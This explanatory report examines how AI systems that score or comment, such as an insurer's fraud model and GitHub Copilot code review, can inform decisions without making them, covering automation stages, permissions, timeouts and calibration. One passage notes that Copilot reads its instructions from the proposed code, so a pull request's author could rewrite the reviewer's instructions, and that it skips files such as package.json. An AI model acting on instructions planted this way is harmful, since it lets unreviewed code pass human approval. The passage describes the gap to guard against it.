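# AI systems that inform a decision without making it: how they are designed and what they should tell the people and programs that use their output

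## What does it mean for an AI system to leave a decision to someone else?

An AI system informs a decision without making it when it produces a score, label, ranking, comment, draft or recommendation, and a person or another program then decides what happens. For instance, a bank's model scores a loan application, and a loan officer approves or refuses the loan. A code-review tool comments on a change to a program, and the programmer edits the change or ignores the comment. The bank's engineers could instead have the score trigger a refusal letter automatically. Whether they do is a design choice, largely separate from how accurate the model is.

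### One claim, from arrival to payment

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day, and a program checks every one. Fifty of the claims are fraudulent, but nobody at the insurer knows which.

A customer files a claim for a laptop stolen from a car. The filing automatically starts a program, which retrieves the form, the policy and the customer's earlier claims, and compares them with past claims that investigators found to be honest or fraudulent. Its score, a 20% chance of fraud, appears on a claims handler's screen with remarks that the policy is three weeks old and the form has no police report number. The handler rings the customer, gets the number and approves the claim, and a payment program transfers the money.

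The decision is made when a claim is approved, and who or what makes it can change even if the fraud model doesn't. Suppose the insurer, to save time, has the payment program immediately pay every claim with a score below 10%, and sends only the rest to handlers. The model produces the same scores as before, but a rule now decides for most customers, and no person looks at a fraudulent claim that scored 6%. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) make a similar distinction, in which recommendations "become decisions" once they are applied automatically.

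An *automatically invoked system* is an AI system that runs when an event occurs (a claim arrives, a file changes), without a person asking for it each time. Its *output* is the result it passes on, which in the example is the 20%. The *consumer* is the person or program that receives the output and determines what happens next. The handler is a *human consumer*. The payment program, in the version where it pays low-scoring claims by rule, is a *technical consumer*, meaning a program that acts on an output by a rule or by a model of its own. *Supplemental information* is whatever accompanies an output to help the consumer judge it, such as the remarks about the new policy and the missing number. It can include a measure of confidence, an explanation, sources, a list of missing inputs or a statement of known limits.

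A *consequential decision*, such as refusing a claim, is one that materially affects someone's money, health, liberty, work or access to a service, or that is hard to reverse. *Reliance* means acting on an output, and it is appropriate when the consumer follows correct outputs and rejects wrong ones. The handler's accuracy is a poor test of appropriate reliance, because a handler who ignored the program and approved every claim unread would be right on 950 of every 1,000 claims and would catch no fraud.

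### Running without being asked

Systems differ in what triggers them. In *Human-AI Interaction*, a set of university lecture slides on designing AI products, Kang writes that an interaction can occur whenever a new prediction is available, at regular intervals, or only when the user starts it. A person who types a question into a chatbot has chosen when to ask, knows the question and is waiting for the reply. The claims handler, by contrast, receives the score while she is busy with another claim. It answers a question that somebody else framed months earlier, and she may have forty more claims to get through before lunch.

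She may also have little idea of what the program took into account. The textbook chapter *Transparency and Accountability* reports that when researchers asked radiologists what they would want to know about an AI assistant for cancer prognosis, one of their questions was whether it had access to information they did not. Someone who has asked for a result can often ask a follow-up question, but when a number appears on a screen unrequested, the answer has to be displayed with it.

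Sometimes the people affected do not know that there is an output. The same chapter mentions several reports of managers who were unaware that a screening tool was discarding many applicants for their vacancies. It also cites a 2015 study by Motahhare Eslami in which 62 percent of Facebook users did not know that the site selected the posts in their feeds. When stories were missing, participants often assumed that friends had chosen to exclude them. A hiring manager in that position cannot judge whether to rely on the tool, because she thinks the shortlist includes everyone who applied.

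Recent scales of autonomy for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) tend to combine the question of who starts a system with the question of who decides. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents by the role that remains for the user. At its lowest level the user is an "operator", and the agent acts only when the user explicitly invokes it. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey, includes a scale on which an AI "consultant" has a substantive role, but also only when a human invokes it. On both scales, waiting for a request is associated with low autonomy. The claims checker doesn't fit either scale very well, because it runs a thousand times a day without being asked, yet in the original version it has no power over any payment. It seems better to treat the two questions as independent.

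### Four stages, each automated to its own degree

The older way of describing such systems comes from human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Sheridan and Verplank devised a ten-level scale of automation for the remote control of undersea equipment, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the levels that companies now apply to AI agents back to that scale. A weakness of a single scale is that it gives one number to a system that may do some parts of a job entirely by itself and other parts not at all.

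Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore divided the job into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can set the level of automation separately for each. The original version of the claims checker comes out like this:

| Stage | What happens to a claim | Degree of automation |
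|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The program retrieves the form, the policy and earlier claims | Full |
| Analysing | The program computes the 20% | Full |
| Choosing | The handler approves, refuses or investigates | None |
| Acting | The payment program transfers the money | Full, once the handler approves |

Leaving a decision to someone else, in these terms, means keeping automation low at the choosing stage, whatever its level at other stages. Automation can also vary within the choosing stage. The program could list the handler's options, recommend one, or refuse the claim automatically unless she objects within an hour. She has a say in all three versions, but in the last one the program refuses the claim if she does nothing.

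Some experimental evidence supports treating the step from analysing to choosing as special. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch and Wickens, 2013) combined the results of 18 experiments. As automation increased, people and machines together did better at routine work, and workload fell somewhat. When the automation failed, however, people with more of it coped worse and understood their situation less well. These losses were most likely where automation supported the choice of action as well as the analysis. A plausible reading for the insurer is that a handler who gets a score still has to look at the claim in order to choose, but can accept "refuse" without looking.

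How far this applies to an actual claims office is uncertain. In a reply to another human factors researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of stages and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and that predictions can differ from real-life observations. The 18 experiments make the boundary a sensible place to start a design, but the insurer would still have to test it with its own handlers.

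Others object to what the four stages leave out. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes them as addressing what the machine should do, and proposes asking what the person and machine should achieve together. By filling in the table, the insurer establishes that a handler chooses, but not whether she can choose well when she is shown only the figure 20%. The paper also cites Ben Shneiderman's argument that a system can have both high automation and high human control, contrary to the older assumption that more of one means less of the other. The claims checker is a modest example, since three of its four stages are fully automatic and the handler can still do as she likes with any claim.

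### Automate, prompt, organise, annotate

Software engineers have a more practical vocabulary for how an output reaches the person. Hulten's (2018) chapter *Modes of Intelligent Interaction*, in a textbook on building AI products, lists four approaches (automating, prompting, organising and annotating) and hybrids of them. Kang's slides, for which the book is required reading, group the last three as ways to "augment" the user rather than automate.

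A system automates a decision when it takes the action on the user's behalf. For example, the checker refuses the suspicious claim, and the handler finds out afterwards or never. In *ML Systems Fail, Part I*, a practitioner's talk, Shopeju (2023) defines automating as acting without giving the user a chance to approve or decline, and says it is worthwhile only when the predictions are very good and mistakes have minor consequences.

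A system prompts when it asks a person whether to take an action. For example, a box opens over the claim asking "Send to investigators?", and the handler answers. Shopeju would accept a somewhat less reliable model here because the handler can say no, but an unreliable one would keep interrupting her with needless questions.

A system organises when it selects or orders what the user sees. For example, the checker sorts the day's 1,000 claims so that the most suspicious come first. Organising is suitable when there are many options.

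Annotation adds information to a display that the user is already looking at. The 20% and the two remarks on the laptop claim are an example. The handler can overlook them because they don't interrupt anyone.

The two classifications match fairly well. A program that annotates stops after analysis and leaves the whole choice to the handler. A program that prompts does part of the choosing, because it has already picked the action it proposes to her. A program that automates also chooses and acts.

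Organising is harder to classify, because how much of the decision a ranking leaves to people depends on how far down the list they get. All 1,000 claims are still on the list, but if the office can investigate only 200 a day and starts at the top, the order determines which claims are investigated. A fraudulent claim in 600th place escapes investigation, just as it would if the program had approved it.

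Kang also gives rules of thumb for choosing between the modes. A task suits automation when the user lacks the knowledge or ability to do it, when it is boring, repetitive or dangerous, or when its effect can be reversed. It suits augmentation when the stakes are high and someone must be accountable, when users have trouble telling the AI what they need, or when they enjoy doing the task themselves. Claims checking meets conditions for both, because reading 1,000 forms is repetitive and wrongly refusing a family the money to repair their roof is a high-stakes error. One solution is to split the task, so that the program gathers and sorts on its own and only a person can refuse a claim. Another is to make the action easier to undo. *Planning for Mistakes* (Kaestner and Vasilescu, 2025), a more recent set of lecture slides, includes an appeals process as one way to do that.

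### Reasons to leave the decision, and reasons not to

The usual argument for leaving the decision to a person starts from a difference in information. Kaestner and Vasilescu write that AI is better at statistics over many cases and factors, while people understand the context and how the data came about, and often do better where data are thin. The handler may know that a hailstorm hit the town last night, so forty similar claims from one street are no sign of a fraud ring. If the program has no weather data, its scores for that street will be misleading. Kaestner and Vasilescu sum up the division of labour with a question, "AI for prediction, human for judgment?"

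Costs of error differ as well, even between consumers who receive the same output. Say that an investigation costs the insurer $100 and always uncovers fraud where there is any. A 20% chance of fraud on a $400 claim is an expected loss of $80, so it is cheaper to pay. On a claim for $8,000 the expected loss is $1,600, and an investigation is well worth it. An insurer that also cares about the distress of honest customers under investigation would draw the line somewhere else again. None of these figures is in the score, which means that two companies could buy the same program and rightly treat the same 20% in different ways. (All this supposes that 20% means what it appears to mean.)

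*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) calls turning people from active controllers into passive monitors a potentially problematic design choice, especially where society still holds them responsible for the outcome. Kang's slides include a case from a hospital in Panama City in 2001. Therapists drew the shape of the treatment area and software computed the radiation settings, but drawing the same shape in a different order doubled the dose. Twenty-eight patients received overdoses and eight died, and the therapists faced charges of second-degree murder. The software was not AI, and it had left the therapists formally in charge. People who will be held responsible for a result have a strong claim to a real choice about it, and to the information they need to make that choice.

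But human review takes time and money. At six minutes a claim, reading all 1,000 claims takes 100 hours of work a day, which requires about thirteen full-time handlers, and the 950 honest customers have to wait. *Transparency and Accountability* points out that organisations often automate where human decisions would be too slow or too expensive, so reviewing every case is not feasible. The fraud teams and content moderators at large social-media platforms already report rushing through the small share of posts that reach them. The chapter argues that human oversight may be part of the cost of doing business responsibly, and that a product that cannot cover this cost may not be viable in its planned form. This is a fair answer to a company with thin margins, but it does less to address the delay for customers who need help quickly, such as someone with a leaking roof.

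A more awkward objection is that people may decide worse than the system. Companies often promote automated decisions as more consistent and objective than human ones, and a human reviewer can bring back the biases and inconsistencies that automation was supposed to remove. *Transparency and Accountability* responds with the view of sociologists that people will accept a bureaucracy only if its officials have some discretion over individual cases. Both are arguments rather than measurements, and the second concerns acceptance, so it could be true even if the officials made more mistakes. Whether an insurer's handlers decide better than its program depends on how good they are and what they know that the program lacks.

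Whether a system leaves a decision to people also depends on whether they use what they know. Kaestner and Vasilescu warn of fatigue from too many notifications, of complacency, and of people "just following predictions", which researchers call automation bias. They also ask whether the human is sometimes there only for compliance or protection from liability. If an insurer's thirteen handlers approve or refuse whatever the score suggests, the program is in effect making the decisions. The insurer still pays thirteen salaries, and its customers wait longer than they would without the handlers.

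## How is a system built so that its output does not become the decision?

An insurer can't force its claims handlers to think about each claim, but it can avoid building a system that decides for them. The engineers have to settle what the program may do, what form its output takes, and what happens when nobody responds. They also have to settle how easily a handler can dismiss or correct the output, whether anyone can undo the action that follows, and who may later widen the program's authority. A careless choice on any of these points can turn the output into the decision, even if the other choices are sound.

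### What the program has permission to do

The fraud program only needs to read claims and write a score, so the engineers can give it an account that can't refuse claims. An instruction such as "never refuse a claim without a handler's agreement" is weaker protection, because a bug or a badly written update can defeat it.

If the program runs under a handler's own login, it can do whatever she can, and the insurer's records will show her name beside refusals she never saw. This shortcut is tempting because her login already has access to everything.

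A program's permissions can also allow more than they appear to. Suppose the program may change a claim's status to "suspicious", and a program in another department sends a refusal letter for every suspicious claim that stays open for a week. By letting the first program set that status, the engineers have unknowingly let it cause refusals. To find out what a program can do, they have to trace everything it writes to whatever reads it.

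### The form of the output

For the laptop claim, the program could write a comment ("no police report number"), give a score of 20%, rank the possible actions, or recommend a single action. Each does a little more of the handler's work than the one before. Onnasch and Wickens's findings about automating the choice are a reason to leave out the recommendation.

Presentation can turn a score into a recommendation. If a designer shows every score above 15% in red, the laptop claim's 20% looks like advice to refuse, and whoever picked 15% has made part of the handler's decision for her. A designer who preselects "refuse" on the handler's form makes even more of the decision. A list of ranked options may also leave out a useful one. A handler who sees "approve", "investigate" and "refuse" may not think of paying part of the claim, especially when she is in a hurry.

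Andersen and Maalej's *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop* (2023) describes ten ways to combine people with machine learning. For high-stakes work such as medical diagnosis, they propose a pattern in which the system offers one or more suggestions, perhaps with evidence or a measure of certainty, as a second opinion for the expert who decides. They warn that the expert may get too many recommendations or blindly trust false evidence. The pattern is also poorly suited to large workloads, because a person still has to decide every case.

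### What happens if nobody responds

When the workload is large, some outputs never get an answer. If two of the insurer's thirteen handlers are ill, the other eleven can read 880 of the day's 1,000 claims (80 each), leaving 120 unread at closing time.

Something will happen to those 120 claims, even if it is only a delay. If the system pays them after a timeout, it will probably pay about six fraudulent ones. If it refuses them, it will refuse about 114 honest claims. If it pays those with low scores and refuses those with high scores, the score becomes the decision for every claim that no handler reached. In a week with two handlers off sick, the timeout settles 12% of all claims, though the insurer may think of it as a fallback for emergencies.

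Leaving the claims open avoids this, although the customer with the leaking roof has to wait. A reasonable design holds each claim, alerts a particular supervisor and shows her the urgent cases first. If the insurer needs a timeout, it should pick an action it can reverse, and it shouldn't tell customers that a handler reviews every claim.

### How easily people can dismiss or correct the output

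Suppose a handler can click once to accept the program's recommendation to refuse a claim, but has to write a paragraph and get a supervisor's signature to override it. By her thirtieth claim of the day, she will probably accept some refusals she doubts. The insurer has good reason to ask for explanations, which show where the program goes wrong, but handlers could give much of the same information with far less effort by choosing from a short menu of reasons.

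Dismissing a wrong output doesn't correct the error behind it. Say the laptop's owner has been a customer for ten years but recently renewed under a new policy number, so the program treats the policy as three weeks old. If the handler only closes the remark, it will reappear with the customer's next claim. Letting her correct the date and have the program score the claim again also helps the next handler. One of Andersen and Maalej's patterns is a button for overwriting or relabelling a wrong prediction, though they caution that frequent corrections can distract people from their work.

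Designers can also add a step before a person accepts an output. Microsoft's *Responsible AI*, the company's current design guidance, calls for "friction points" that make users think critically before they act on AI output. If the step adds thirty seconds to each of 1,000 claims a day, it takes more than eight hours, or the work of one more handler. The insurer could add the step only to refusals, where a mistake hurts an honest customer.

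### Whether anyone can undo the action

Acting on a doubtful output is safer if the insurer can reverse the result, but somebody has to notice the mistake in time. A customer whose claim the insurer wrongly refuses will notice, and can appeal if she knows how, but a fraudster who receives a payment won't report it. The insurer could hold payments overnight to give handlers a chance to catch errors, though honest customers would wait a day longer for their money.

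It is careless to let a program refuse claims itself just because customers can appeal. Only customers with the time and confidence to complain would then get errors corrected.

### Who may widen the system's authority

Most of these choices end up as settings that somebody can change. Suppose the insurer starts with no automatic payments. In December there is a backlog, so an operations manager sets the payment program to pay all claims that score below 10%. In March a colleague raises the limit to 15%. Both may see this as managing the workload and may not notice how many decisions they have taken away from the handlers.

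The insurer could require a second person to approve any such change, and have the change expire unless someone renews it. It could also make authority easier to reduce than to expand, for example by letting any handler turn automatic payments off but allowing only a director to turn them on.

### GitHub Copilot code review

Many programmers use the website GitHub to store code and edit it together. To change a project, a programmer opens a *pull request*, a proposed set of changes that colleagues can discuss. Many projects require one or more approvals before someone can *merge* the changes, or add them to the project. Copilot code review is an AI system that comments on pull requests. By March 2026, it accounted for more than one in five code reviews on the site, according to GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*.

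By default, someone has to request each Copilot review. But programmers can have Copilot automatically review every pull request they open, and the owners of a project or organisation can turn on automatic reviews for others. Copilot then reviews each pull request when it opens and, optionally, while it is still a draft or each time its author adds changes. A review runs if either the personal or the project setting is on, so a programmer can't use her own settings to stop reviews of drafts or new changes that a project's owners have turned on.

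The default output is a "Comment" review, which neither approves the pull request nor requests changes. It doesn't count as a required approval or block the merge. If nobody responds, the comments have no effect on the code. GitHub labels each comment "High", "Medium" or "Low" in severity, and many comments include an edit that the programmer can apply in a couple of clicks. In the editor VS Code, applying an edit changes the file but doesn't commit the change (record it in the project's history), so the programmer can inspect the result first.

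A programmer can easily dismiss a comment from Copilot by resolving or hiding it, and GitHub also lets her mark it "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect". Correcting Copilot is harder. It doesn't receive her replies, though her colleagues can see them, and a later review may repeat comments she has already resolved or voted down. For a more lasting correction, she can add a file of instructions to the project, for instance to explain that an odd-looking pattern is intentional.

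She will need to dismiss comments fairly often. In November 2026 GitHub published results from its own tests, which Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* reproduces. At the default "Balanced" level of effort, 75% of Copilot's findings were real issues. At 1.14 findings per review, 100 reviews would produce 114 findings, nearly 30 of them wrong. Developers fixed 70% of the findings in the most severe category by the time they merged, so they evidently don't treat the comments as mandatory. It's unclear how many of the findings they didn't fix were wrong.

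A project can make the comments more than advisory without changing Copilot. Microsoft's training course *Catching issues early and automating reviews with Copilot* suggests that teams require programmers to resolve all conversations before merging, to encourage them to read the feedback. An unresolved comment then holds up the merge, though a programmer can still resolve it without following it.

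### Approvals that count

Until September 2026, only people could give the required approvals. A year earlier, GitHub's *Using Copilot code review* told users that Copilot "always" leaves a "Comment" review. In April 2026, Microsoft's *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com* still described Copilot's role as advisory and told readers to rely on human reviewers for final sign-off.

On 1 September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* announced that every review now includes an *approval assessment*, which states whether Copilot considers the pull request ready to approve but doesn't count towards the required approvals. Administrators can now also let Copilot submit approvals that count in the same way as a colleague's.

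Counted approvals are off by default. Enterprise administrators can forbid them everywhere or let each organisation choose. An organisation can permit them in all or some of its projects, or let each project's administrators decide. Those administrators can also limit approvals to certain file paths, so a team could let Copilot approve changes to help pages but not to payment code. If the author adds changes after Copilot approves, the approval lapses, as a person's would. In late October 2026, GitHub's documentation still listed approvals as a preview feature that was off by default.

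| Step | By default | With counted approvals switched on |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a review | A person asks, or an automatic setting applies | No change |
| Responding to comments | The programmer follows or ignores them | No change |
| Judging whether the change is ready | Copilot gives an assessment, and people decide what to do with it | Copilot can turn its assessment into an approval |
| Giving a required approval | A person | A person, or Copilot on permitted files |
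| Merging | A person merges, or sets the merge to happen automatically | No change, but possibly no person has approved the code |

GitHub's second change takes effect only where administrators permit it, and they may not be the programmers who will have to repair the code if an approval turns out to be wrong. But GitHub added the assessment to every review, so a human reviewer now sees a recommendation on the question she has to answer, even where counted approvals are off.

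How much of the decision moves to Copilot depends on a project's other settings. GitHub's *Automatically merging a pull request* explains that a person with write access can set a pull request to merge as soon as it has the required approvals and has passed any required checks. Suppose a project requires one approval, which can come from Copilot. A programmer opens a pull request and switches on automatic merging, Copilot approves, and the code enters the project without anyone but its author having read it. The programmer chose to merge the code before the review took place.

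The limits on file paths are important for two reasons. Copilot doesn't review some files, including package.json, which lists the outside software a project uses, even though a change there can bring in harmful code. It also takes its project-specific instructions from the proposed version of the code. This lets teams test new instructions before merging them, but it also lets the author of a change rewrite the reviewer's instructions in the same pull request. These gaps matter little when the review is only a comment, but an administrator who lets Copilot's approvals count should probably require a person to approve changes to both kinds of file.

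Copilot also misses many problems. In GitHub's tests, it found 61% of real issues at the default level and 67% at the most expensive one. GitHub estimated these shares by comparing Copilot's findings with issues that people or other AI agents had identified. The comparison couldn't include issues that everyone missed, so the true shares may be lower. Human reviewers also miss bugs, and Copilot's approval may be enough for a spelling correction on a help page. For riskier code, approval by Copilot alone is hard to reconcile with GitHub's own advice to supplement Copilot's feedback with a human review.

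GitHub had given administrators a similar choice six months earlier for its coding agent, a separate product that writes code and opens pull requests. By default, automated workflows such as tests don't run on the agent's code until a person presses a button, because the workflows may have access to secrets such as passwords. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) describes a setting that lets administrators remove this step to get test results faster, at some risk to security.

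In those two cases an administrator widens Copilot's authority on purpose, but people can also do so by accident. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2025) gave automatic reviews their own rule, so that teams could choose how often they ran. On 20 July 2026 GitHub launched another product, Code Quality, and switching it on also made Copilot review every pull request for a project's main version. Users objected that adding a reviewer should be their choice, and on 7 August GitHub (2026) reversed the change, turning the settings off wherever administrators hadn't edited them. These reviews were only comments, so the mistake was mostly a nuisance. If the same switch had let Copilot's approvals count, some projects might have lost their human approval step without anybody deciding to remove it.

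### What published guidance asks for, and the evidence behind it

Much of this advice is older than Copilot. *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi et al., 2019), written mostly by people at Microsoft, lists 18 guidelines, three of which concern a person's power over an output. Users should be able to dismiss or ignore an unwanted AI service easily, and to edit, refine or recover when the system is wrong. When the system is uncertain about what the user wants, it should ask or do less. For the insurer, this last guideline might mean that the program lists what is missing from a confusing claim and makes no recommendation.

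To test the guidelines, the researchers asked 49 design practitioners to look for examples of 20 popular products following or breaking them. This is decent evidence that designers can understand the guidelines and apply them to many kinds of product. But the researchers didn't measure whether people made better decisions with products that followed them. Many of the products were also like music recommenders, where a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds of the user's time. Wrongly refusing a claim is a much more serious error, and a handler may never find out that she made it.

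Microsoft's current guidance has additional requirements for agents. Users should be able to approve or reject an agent's actions before they happen. Designers should tell users how to correct or reverse those actions, what triggers the agent, what it has access to and what it may do. The guidance has no direct counterpart to the older advice about doing less when in doubt. The nearest requirements are notes about limited capabilities and a disclaimer on all AI-generated content. A disclaimer on every claim doesn't help a handler tell which scores are uncertain.

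Microsoft's rubric scores designs from 0 to 3 on each of nine criteria. A product fails automatically if it scores 0 or 1 for preventing overreliance or for telling users about an agent's autonomy. No such rule applies to user control, so a product with a 1 for control and full marks elsewhere would get an A and the verdict "Ready to ship", with 25 out of 27 points (93%). Yet a 1 means that the controls for changing or refining the output are hard to find, or that some users can't use them.

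Microsoft cites no studies for these requirements. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (Zhao and Xu, 2025) gives a reason for them: AI systems' errors are harder to predict and trace than those of ordinary software, so people need ways to correct or override them. That is a sensible argument for a dismiss button, but it doesn't show that people will use it at the right times. To test this, the insurer could give half its handlers one-click dismissal and require the paragraph and the supervisor's signature from the other half. It could then use claims that investigators had already settled to compare how often each group overrode wrong outputs and how often it overrode right ones.

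## Does a confidence score help the consumer decide?

The laptop claim's score of 20% is useful to the handler only if about 20 of every 100 claims with that score turn out to be fraudulent. A *confidence score* is a number that expresses how likely an output is to be correct, and *calibration* is agreement between such numbers and actual frequencies. A system is perfectly calibrated if, for every score s,

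P(correct | score = s) = s.

Outputs with a score of 80% are correct 80% of the time. The fraud program's output is "this claim is fraudulent", so a score of 20% also means 80% confidence that the claim is honest.

### Measuring calibration

To check the program, the insurer can group claims by score and count the frauds in each group. Suppose investigators look into all 1,000 of one day's claims and find the following:

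| Score | Claims | Fraudulent claims | Actual fraud rate | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 800 | 8 | 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 150 | 15 | 10% | 0 |
| 40% | 30 | 15 | 50% | 10 |
| 90% | 20 | 12 | 60% | 30 |

The *expected calibration error*, a common summary, is the average gap between the score and the actual rate, with each group weighted by its size. For N claims in groups of size n, it is the sum over the groups of (n/N) × |actual rate − score|. Here it is 0.03 × 10 + 0.02 × 30, or 0.9 percentage points.

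The program is badly overconfident about the claims that a handler would most like to refuse, even though its expected calibration error is below one point. If she trusts the 90% score and refuses all 20 claims, she turns away eight honest customers instead of the two she expected. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a low expected calibration error only loosely limits how much a consumer can lose by trusting the scores. The insurer should therefore look at the whole table, especially at scores near the points where its handlers would change what they do.

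A well-calibrated program can also be useless. Since 5% of all claims are fraudulent, a program that gave every claim a score of 5% would have a calibration error of zero but wouldn't help anyone find the fraudulent ones.

Many models are poorly calibrated to begin with. A neural network typically scales its scores for the possible answers so that they add up to 100%, but this doesn't make them match how often each answer is correct. Engineers can correct the scores afterwards with cases the model hasn't trained on, for example by turning every 90% into 60%. To do this, they need to know which claims were fraudulent, and an insurer normally finds out only about the claims it investigates. To check the low scores, it would have to investigate a random sample of customers it doesn't suspect.

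### From a probability to a decision

As before, an investigation always uncovers fraud, but suppose that it now costs $50 and that catching a fraud saves $1,000. If p is the chance of fraud, an investigation saves p × $1,000 on average. It is worthwhile when

p × $1,000 > $50, so p > 5%.

Refusing a claim without an investigation is riskier. Say that wrongly refusing an honest claim costs the insurer $4,000 in complaints, legal fees and lost customers. Compared with paying the claim, refusing it is worthwhile when

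p × $1,000 > (1 − p) × $4,000, so p > $4,000 / $5,000 = 80%.

At 20%, the laptop claim is worth investigating, and the handler's phone call was a cheap way to do that. Refusing the claim outright would save $200 on average and cost $3,200.

An insurer that puts the cost of a wrongful refusal at $9,000 would refuse only when the score is above 90%. The 80% threshold also assumes that the handler can only pay or refuse. If she can also investigate, at a cost of $50, refusing outright is better only when the expected cost of wronging an honest customer, (1 − p) × $4,000, is below $50, which requires a score above 98.75%.

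If the program gives only a label, whoever set the cut-off has already made some of these choices for her. Suppose it labels a claim "fraudulent" when the score is above 50% and "honest" otherwise. On the day in the table, it would label 20 claims fraudulent. Investigating those would cost $1,000 and catch 12 frauds, for a net saving of $11,000. With the scores, the insurer could investigate all 200 claims above 5%, which would cost $10,000 and catch 42 frauds, for a net saving of $32,000. The 50% cut-off therefore costs the insurer $21,000 that day, and whoever chose it may not have known what an investigation costs.

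Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, note that a simple threshold is the best possible rule for someone who goes by a calibrated score alone. If a handler knew nothing beyond what the program had already used, another program could apply the thresholds for her. Hullman and colleagues point out that automation should then give the best decisions, though an organisation may still want a person involved for reasons of liability. The case for a human consumer is stronger when she has information of her own, such as news of last night's hailstorm, but then she has to combine it with the score.

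### Do people use the scores well?

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested whether seeing an AI's confidence scores changes how people use its predictions and improves their decisions. They asked 72 online workers to predict whether people in US census data earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each person, such as age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice cases with feedback, they worked through 40 more. In each, they made a prediction and then chose whether to keep it or use the AI's. They earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two cents for each wrong one.

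Some participants saw a confidence score, worded as "correct N times out of 10" on similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores were well calibrated, and they chose equal numbers of cases from five confidence levels so that participants would see many uncertain predictions.

The scores did affect whom participants trusted. Those who saw no score adopted the AI's prediction about equally often at every level of confidence. Those who saw a score adopted the prediction more often when confidence was above 80%, and seemingly slightly less often when it was below 60%. The pattern was similar when participants had to choose between their own answer and the AI's without seeing what the AI had predicted.

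Their final answers, however, were not significantly more accurate. Participants alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75%, and both tended to struggle with the same cases. When a low score led someone to keep her own answer, that answer was usually no better than the AI's. When the score was high, she and the AI mostly agreed already, so switching offered little benefit. The experiment had only nine people in each of its eight groups, so it could have missed a modest improvement. But the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that an insurer should check whether its handlers outperform the program on low-confidence claims before relying on them to catch the program's mistakes.

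The experiment also included a version in which the AI had no access to marital status, the most important fact, and participants knew this. Their use of the AI hardly changed. That was reasonable, because the AI was nearly as accurate without it (83% against 84% in a separate test), so knowing a person's marital status gave participants little advantage over the AI.

The results above were for good scores. In *Beyond Predictions* (2025), which also tested bad ones, people who saw an AI helper's confidence were more likely to follow wrong advice when the helper was overconfident than when its confidence was appropriate. A fraud program that gives honest claims scores of 90% could therefore do more harm if it shows the score than if it doesn't.

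### Knowing when to trust oneself

A handler who learns that the program is 70% sure still has to judge how likely she is to be right herself. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an analysis of 206 answers, from 27 people, that initially differed from an AI's. People with the lowest confidence in their own answer switched to the AI's 82% of the time, and those with the highest did so 36% of the time. The group was small and the researchers ran this analysis after the fact, but it makes sense for people to rely more on the AI when they are less confident, though this leads to good decisions only if they tend to be more confident when they are right.

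Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, argue that people's confidence often doesn't match their accuracy, and tried to measure each person's chance of being right instead of relying on how sure the person felt. They used the same income task and had each participant first judge 20 cases alone. A program inferred the rules the participant seemed to be following, and the participant corrected any that looked wrong. For each new case, the program applied those rules to similar past cases with known answers and calculated how often the participant would have been right.

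The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups for another 20 cases, and analysed 289 of the 293 complete responses. The AI's own accuracy was 70%.

| What participants received | Accuracy of final decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| The AI's recommendation and confidence | 72.0% |
| The same, plus the participant's estimated chance of being right | 75.8% |
| A request to decide first whenever the participant was more likely to be right than the AI | 76.7% |
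| The AI's explanation, but no recommendation when the participant was more likely to be right | 75.4% |

Showing only the AI's confidence didn't help. It made people accept more correct recommendations, but also more wrong ones. The three methods that used the person's own chance of being right did better by three to five points. Compared with showing the AI's confidence, only asking people to decide first made a statistically significant difference (p = .027), though the other two methods came close (p = .078 each).

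Hiding the recommendation sometimes deprived people of correct advice, and about a quarter of those who saw an estimate of their own ability doubted it. An insurer could estimate its handlers' ability more easily than the researchers estimated their participants', because it has years of the handlers' past decisions. But it would need to know which of those decisions were wrong, and it would be monitoring employees' individual error rates, which they may reasonably dislike.

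### Why a calibrated score can still mislead

Even a handler who is good at judging claims can have trouble combining her judgment with a well-calibrated score. Consider 200 claims, half with a score of 20% and half with a score of 40%. Before seeing the score, a handler reads each claim and notes whether she finds it suspicious:

| Handler's view | Score of 20% | Score of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Not suspicious | 3 of 80 fraudulent (4%) | 4 of 20 fraudulent (20%) |
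| Suspicious | 17 of 20 fraudulent (85%) | 36 of 80 fraudulent (45%) |
| All claims | 20 of 100 fraudulent (20%) | 40 of 100 fraudulent (40%) |

The bottom row shows that the program is perfectly calibrated. The handler's suspicions are also informative, since 53% of the claims she suspects are fraudulent, compared with 7% of the others. But among the claims she suspects, those with the lower score are much more likely to be fraudulent.

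This could happen if her reasons for suspicion vary with the score. On claims with a 40% score, she is often suspicious because of something the program has also detected, such as a three-week-old policy, so her suspicion adds little. When she is suspicious despite a low score, it is usually because of something the program can't detect, such as a customer who contradicts himself on the phone.

If she can only pay or refuse, and refuses when the true risk is above 80%, she should refuse suspicious claims that score 20% and pay suspicious claims that score 40%. Hardly anyone would do this, because a sensible person who refuses a claim at 20% would also refuse it at 40%, other things being equal. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that even when a score is perfectly calibrated and a person's own confidence rises and falls with the true risk, sometimes no rule that treats higher confidence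 as a reason for more trust gives the best decisions.

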